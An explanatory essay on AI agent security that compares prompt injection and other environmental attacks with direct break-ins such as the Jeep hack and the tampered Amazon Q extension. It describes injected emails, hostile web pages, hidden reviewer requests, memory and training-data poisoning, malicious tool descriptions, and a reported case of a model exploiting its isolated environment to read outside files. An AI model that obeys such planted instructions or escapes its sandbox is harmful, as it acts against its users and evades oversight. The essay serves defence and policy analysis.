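Restrictions need testing like any other software. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its isolated environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. No planted instruction caused the incident, but an attacker who hijacked such a model might benefit from the same weakness.

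For cars, the broadest restriction is to narrow the operational design domain, ISO's term for the conditions a driving system is designed to work in. A maker can also restrict a single function, for example by letting a sign lower the cruise-control speed but requiring confirmation from a map or the driver before any increase. A strip of tape like McAfee's would then not be enough to make the car speed up. The car would sometimes be slow to respond to a genuine higher limit, and a forged low limit could still make it brake on a fast road.

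### Asking a person first

Handing over authority means the agent prepares an action and a person decides whether it goes ahead. Atlas is designed to ask for confirmation before certain important steps, such as completing a purchase or sending an email, and OpenAI advises users to check each request carefully. OpenAI's account of the resignation letter does not mention a confirmation request, so the test does not show whether one would have protected the user. Atlas also has a "Watch Mode", which is meant to keep users aware of what the agent is doing on sensitive sites.

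The evidence suggests that people often miss bad requests. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, testers stopped only about one dangerous command in seven. People may be more careful with a bank transfer than with a programming command. But the danger in that experiment was obvious, and a competent attacker would try to make the request look routine.

An example with invented numbers shows why attention fades. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 5,000 results from an attack. The user will see a hostile request about once every 100 days. If each request takes three seconds to read, the user will read harmless requests for more than four hours for every hostile one. A user who did no better than Anthropic's testers would still approve most of the hostile requests.

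Confirmation requests are more useful when they are rare and informative. In the example with Anna, the program could approve messages to her automatically and ask the user only about other addresses. It could add that the new address came from an email and not from the user's instructions. The program should word the request itself, because a hijacked agent could describe the action misleadingly. Combining a restriction with confirmation would also allow the invoice to reach the new accountant.

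It is safer to always require approval for certain types of action, such as payments, than to rely on the agent to ask when it is unsure. An agent that has mistaken a stranger's instruction for the user's wish has no reason to doubt it, so it may never ask.

Automated cars have the same difficulty. At level 3 of driving automation, ISO expects a "fallback-ready user", who can take over when the system reaches its limits. Its examples of such limits include a sensor blocked by ice, which a car may be able to detect. But a car that misreads a sign with high confidence will not alert the user. At level 4, the system itself must bring the car to a lower-risk state, called a "minimal risk condition", when it cannot complete the trip.

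An email assistant can easily do the equivalent by saving the message as a draft. The user can then take an hour to decide, whereas a driver may have a second or two. Stopping a car is also not always safe, as when a taxi blocked an ambulance in Austin.

### Can anyone remove the weakness?

In December 2025, the NCSC and OpenAI both warned that prompt injection may never be fully solved. David C bases this view on an older security problem called the confused deputy, in which someone without privileges tricks a privileged program into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

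OpenAI was more optimistic about how far the risk could fall. It hoped that users would one day trust an agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". That is a lower standard than a guarantee, since competent colleagues sometimes fall for scams. That standard may be good enough for an assistant that sorts newsletters, but a company would normally require a second signature before a colleague could make a large payment.

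Research published since then has not overturned either statement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) goes further than the NCSC and conjectures, without proof, that persistent attackers will always find a way past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 show that training can make such attacks much harder, but the company still described robustness as "far from solved" in July 2026. Adaptive attackers have also defeated defences for which near-zero attack success rates were once reported.

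The proof in *The LLMbda Calculus* is consistent with these warnings because it concerns the program around the model. That program can prevent some of the consequences even if the model remains easy to confuse. The NCSC's advice is similar, and David C cites CaMeL as an early example of protection through design.

Restrictions can also help a company notice attacks. David C recommends logging failed uses of tools, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. A model that ignores a planted instruction may leave no sign that anyone tried. But a program that blocks a message to an unlisted address can record the attempt, and the company can find the email that caused it before the attacker sends a better one.

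## How these attacks compare with breaking into the system

Two attacks that broke into the system itself, one on a car and one on a coding assistant, give a standard for judging environmental attacks. In 2015, researchers took control of a Jeep over the mobile phone network, and its maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In July 2025, a hacker added a destructive instruction to the code of Amazon's Q assistant, and Amazon released the altered code to customers.

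### The Jeep

In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) describe an attack on a 2014 Jeep Cherokee that worked from anywhere in the United States and affected steering and braking. It required no physical access to the car and no action by the driver. According to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, the pair cut the Jeep's transmission and later its brakes in a demonstration for Wired, and the car ended up in a ditch.

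The weakness was in the car's internet-connected radio. Fiat Chrysler's American company told the regulator that a communications port was unintentionally left open, so the radio accepted commands from unauthenticated sources (FCA US, 2015). An outside security test had found the problem in January 2014. The company began correcting new cars in July 2014, but owners of older cars got no update until July 2015.

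The attack depended on Sprint's mobile network, and Sprint blocked the port, as CISA's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles (FCA) Uconnect Vulnerability* (2015) explains. This ended the long-range risk within days, without any action by owners. The repair also included a software update, which took much longer because someone had to install it in each car. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that 38 per cent of the cars had the remedy by late October 2015 and 98.6 per cent by July 2017.

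Fiat Chrysler agreed to a recall at the regulator's request but denied that the weakness was legally a defect. Its letter to owners, FCA's *Important Safety Recall*, nevertheless said that a safety defect existed. The company also called unauthorised remote manipulation "criminal action", according to Automotive Fleet's *Hackers Take Control of 2014 Jeep Cherokee*, but it still agreed to repair the cars.

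The regulator found no confirmed attack by anyone except the researchers. According to its closing summary, reproduced in *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*, it reviewed 30 reports of suspected hacking or theft, 26 of which came in after Wired's article, and concluded that the remedies appeared to have worked.

### Amazon Q

Amazon Q is an AI assistant that helps programmers write code. Its extension for Visual Studio Code, a Microsoft code editor, had nearly one million installs (Toulas, 2025, *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*). On 13 July 2025, a hacker changed the extension's code so that it instructed the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon did not notice the change and released the altered version on 17 July.

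AWS, Amazon's cloud division, reports in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that the hacker broke in using a credential with inappropriate permissions, which they had obtained through a weakness in AWS's service for building software. Amazon told Toulas that this weakness was a "known issue" but didn't say how long it had known about it.

AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running, though Toulas mentions reports that it did run, but harmlessly. In 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the hacker says they wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" and could have done much more damage. AWS replaced the credential, removed the code and released a clean version.

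Toulas dates the clean version to 24 July, the day after security researchers alerted Amazon. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* dates it to 19 July, based on public code records. The code records are better evidence for the date, and they suggest that someone at Amazon removed the code four days before AWS published its warning.

The hacker planted an instruction written in ordinary language. This was a direct compromise because the hacker changed code that Amazon controlled and distributed as its own. If the assistant had read the same instruction in a document, it would have been an environmental attack.

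### The cases side by side

The entries on traces, and on whether a person would notice, are partly judgements, since few of the researchers studied either.

| Case and result | Access needed | What the attacker alters | Who controls it | Would a person notice? | Agents one change can reach | Traces | Does a software update end the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep: steering and brakes affected | The carrier's mobile network | The car's software | Fiat Chrysler | The effects, but not the break-in | One car, though 1.4 million were recalled | Changed software | Yes, once installed |
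| Amazon Q: destructive instruction released, no known damage | A credential for Amazon's code | The released product | Amazon | Only by reading the code | Every copy of that version | Code history, partly deleted | Yes, once installed |
| Tape and stickers: Teslas read 35 mph as 85, and one entered the oncoming lane | A public road | A sign or the road surface | The road authority | Many would see them and suspect nothing | Every passing car with the weakness | The tape or stickers | Possibly, for known patterns |
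| Written signs: models chose the attacker's option in 42 to 93 per cent of cases | A place in the camera's view | The scene | The owner of the place | Yes | Every passing robot that reads the sign | The sign | No, but it may reduce the risk |
| Traffic cones: driverless taxis stopped | A street | The area around the car | Anyone nearby | Yes | One car per cone | The cone | Waymo has not said |
| 50 ride orders: empty taxis filled a street | Customer accounts | Demand for rides | The customers | Yes | All the cars they order | Orders and fees | Probably, with a limit per street |
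| Emails: Atlas sent a resignation letter, and Copilot leaked data | An email address | The inbox | The user, though anyone can add to it | Only by checking the email or the agent's log | Every assistant that reads the email | The email | It closes some routes and makes success rarer |
| Web pages: Claude Code ran a researcher's code in 10 of 15 runs, and 4 of 26 models paid a fraudulent fee | A website | The attacker's own page | The attacker | Often not | Every agent that visits | The page, while it stays up | It makes success rarer |
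| Hidden requests in papers: some models gave higher scores | Permission to submit a paper | The paper | The author | Not by reading it normally | Every AI reviewer that gets the file | The hidden text | For hidden text, possibly; for reworded abstracts, no |
| Invented facts: 28.8 per cent of AI search answers repeated one | A public website | Public information | The attacker or the site's owner | Only with knowledge of the subject | Every service that retrieves the post | The post | No |

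### No break-in, but a wait

Environmental attackers use places already open to them, such as a street, an inbox or a website. Some sites require an account, but anyone can open one. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested agents on copies of six sites, including Amazon and LinkedIn, because users can edit much of their content, such as reviews, comments and profiles.

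The attacker then depends on the agent perceiving the change. Tape on a sign has no effect until a vulnerable car passes, and a hostile email has none until the assistant reads it. Someone hacking the Jeep could choose which car to attack and when.

Suppose 100,000 agents search for a topic, 2 per cent of them open a hostile page, and 5 per cent of those follow its instructions. The attack succeeds against 100 agents. If a better search ranking raises the share that open the page to 10 per cent, the attack succeeds against 500, although the page is no more persuasive. This explains why the criminals whose pages Zscaler found put effort into search rankings.

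Attacks that need no access to the system can still need preparation. Many sticker attacks require inside knowledge of the vision model. The Jeep attack also took long preparation, and FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) says the attack required physical access to a vehicle. This is consistent with the researchers' account if they needed physical access to one car to develop the attack, but not to another car to repeat it.

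### What signatures and access control protect

A software company can digitally sign its code so that a computer can check who issued it and whether anyone has changed it since. Access control limits who may change the code or send commands. Both address the kind of weakness behind the two break-ins. The Jeep's radio should have rejected commands from strangers, and Amazon's credential should have had narrower permissions.

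Even for code, a signature certifies only the source, not the quality. Amazon released the altered extension itself, so the hacker's instruction would also have carried a valid Amazon signature. Access controls also need maintenance. AWS (2026) reports that researchers later found faulty settings in four of its code repositories that could have given an outsider administrative permissions, though no inappropriate code got in that time.

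Neither measure would detect tape on a road sign. A car can run exactly the software its maker signed and still misread the sign. Authenticating a website's address likewise doesn't show that its contents are true. Chu argues more generally, with a proof sketch, that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another. The proof assumes that the layers are separate, and real attacks often cross them. Even so, checking an agent's code clearly doesn't establish whether what the code later reads is true.

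The Jeep's radio and an email assistant have a similar fault, because both accept commands from strangers. Fiat Chrysler could close the port because drivers did not need their cars to accept such commands. But an email assistant has to read strangers' messages to be useful, so its maker can only limit what those messages can make it do.

### A shared weakness and a single change

Many more agents can share a weakness than one change reaches. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, but the demonstration took over only one. A strip of tape reaches only passing cars, while a web page can reach agents anywhere. The change to Amazon's code had the widest guaranteed reach, because Amazon delivered it to everyone who installed that version.

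Code also has more uniform effects than a hostile page. If AWS is right about the syntax error, one mistake by the hacker protected every user. Without it, the code would have started on every affected computer, though the assistant would still have had to follow the instruction. A hostile page may fail with one agent and work with another, even if both run on the same model.

An update can remove an open port or a malicious file completely, but only where someone installs it. AWS warned that the altered version of its software would stay on users' computers until they removed it. Users didn't have to install Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak, but the fix closed only one route of attack.

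### Where the environmental cases differ

Valasek and Miller recount that critics of the first car-hacking research, in 2010, said anyone close enough to a car to attack its network could simply cut a cable. Sceptics of sticker attacks similarly point out that anyone can remove a stop sign. The earlier objection did not apply to the Jeep demonstration, because that attack worked at a distance. The objection still applies to stickers, but hardly to web pages, because their author never needs to be near the victim.

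Some agents misread what is in front of them, while others read an instruction correctly and obey it when they shouldn't. A map can correct a misread speed limit, but in the case of Atlas's resignation letter, the agent needed to check who had given the instruction. The Jeep attacker's command reached the controls without passing through any model of the road, so neither kind of error was involved.

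A wrong action usually leaves an event to investigate, such as a sent email or a payment. After a wrong judgement, such as an undeserved good review, the file that contains the hidden request may be the only evidence.

The cases also differ in whether anyone was harmed and whether anyone meant to cause harm. The Jeep takeover, the tape on the speed-limit sign and the attack on Claude Code were demonstrations. The Amazon hacker altered a real product, authors hid real requests in their papers, and activists stopped real taxis. Criminals set up the payment scam, but nobody has confirmed a victim.

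Whether makers corrected a weakness did not depend on whether anyone had used it in a real attack. The Jeep demonstration led to a recall, but neither Tesla nor Mobileye announced a fix for the 2016 cars that misread the taped sign. Severity justifies some of this difference, because the Jeep's driver could lose the brakes, while the Tesla's driver could still brake. That justification doesn't apply to driverless cars, which have no driver to brake.

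### Who answers for a trick?

In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), Calo, Evtimov and colleagues examined whether American anti-hacking law covers tricking a machine as well as breaking into it. Their case study was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking. They warned that if the law stays unclear, makers of AI products will not know the full extent of their security duties.

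Calo and colleagues argued that failing to anticipate and address tricking is as irresponsible as inadequate security in general. That is persuasive where the maker knows of the weakness, but the duty can't be identical to the one for ordinary security. A maker can reasonably promise to close an open port, but not yet that a model will never misread a sign. It can still test for known tricks and limit the harm they cause.

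Amazon's response to attacks on Q shows how an attack's category can change which work falls to the vendor and which to its customers. AWS gave the July break-in a public vulnerability number and fixed the problem. That summer it also dealt with flaws that let instructions planted in files trigger harmful commands. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) reports that updates made the assistant ask a person before running certain commands. It also advises customers to choose their own security controls under a "shared responsibility" model.

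AWS gave one of these flaws no vulnerability number, although Microsoft had numbered a flaw with the same effect in GitHub Copilot, according to *Amazon Q Developer*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red. The effect on the user's computer therefore did not determine whether a flaw got a number. AWS's fix also left part of the defence to the user, and people often approve harmful commands.

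### Poisoned training data

An attacker can plant misleading examples in a model's training data, either by breaking in and altering the developer's files or by posting the examples publicly and waiting for the developer to collect them. Posting them publicly resembles an environmental attack, but both methods count as direct compromise because they change the model itself before a user runs the agent.

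The developer should be responsible for checking the training data, since users can't inspect it and their own environment may be harmless. If bad examples are found after training, the developer has to retrain or replace the model as well as remove them. Chu cites attacks whose effects survive safety training.

Some poisoned models misbehave only when their input contains a trigger, such as a particular sticker on a sign. Poisoning the model is a direct compromise, and the sticker is the part of the attack that is in the environment. A road authority can protect the cars on that road by removing the sticker, but only the developer can remove the weakness from the model.

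### An assistant's stored memory

A hostile sentence in an assistant's memory is an environmental attack if the assistant saved it, and a direct compromise if an intruder wrote it there. Chu cites MINJA, an attack that planted records in an agent's memory using only queries. MINJA is environmental because the agent saved the records itself. It succeeded in planting them in 98.2 per cent of cases, but that figure doesn't measure how often they later caused harm.

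The maker is responsible for deciding what the assistant may save and for recording where each entry came from. An investigator could use that record to tell a break-in from an environmental attack, even after the original page has disappeared. An update that prevents new entries from environmental attacks leaves the old ones in place until someone deletes them.

Document collections raise the same difficulty. According to The Decoder, Matija Franklin said on social media that a handful of poisoned documents can reliably skew an agent's answers to specific questions. If outsiders are allowed to contribute documents, the company running the collection has to decide how far the agent should trust those documents. If an intruder adds documents, it also has to find out how the intruder got in.

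### Tool descriptions from outsiders

Agents often use tools from other companies, such as a calendar or a payment service. Each tool comes with a written description, which the model reads to decide when and how to use the tool. Chu warns that a malicious supplier can hide instructions in the description and that an agent can't distinguish such a supplier from a legitimate one.

A hostile tool description is an environmental attack if it works only because the model reads it. If the tool also installs code that changes the agent, the attack is a direct compromise. An intruder who alters an honest supplier's tool description has broken into the supplier's systems, but the agent's own software is intact.

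Signatures are more useful for tool descriptions than for road signs because the tool's supplier is known. Someone can approve a description once, and the agent can then refuse any changed version until a person has reviewed it. The company that connects the tool should be responsible for that first approval, and the supplier for keeping the description truthful. The agent's maker should be responsible for letting a description influence actions beyond the tool.

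An attack through project files can become a break-in without influencing the model. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software behind Amazon Q that could automatically run commands from a malicious project's configuration files. The attacker changed only the project the user opened, but the commands could give the attacker direct access to the computer. AWS could fix the flaw completely because it was in ordinary code.

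The OECD's *Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant Vulnerability Exposes Cloud Credentials* (2026) describes the commands as running without the user's consent, but AWS says the user first had to accept a prompt to trust the project. Someone who clicks "trust" to read a project's code may not expect to be letting its files run commands. AWS still gave the flaw an identifier and fixed it, so the user's click did not relieve the company of responsibility for the defect.
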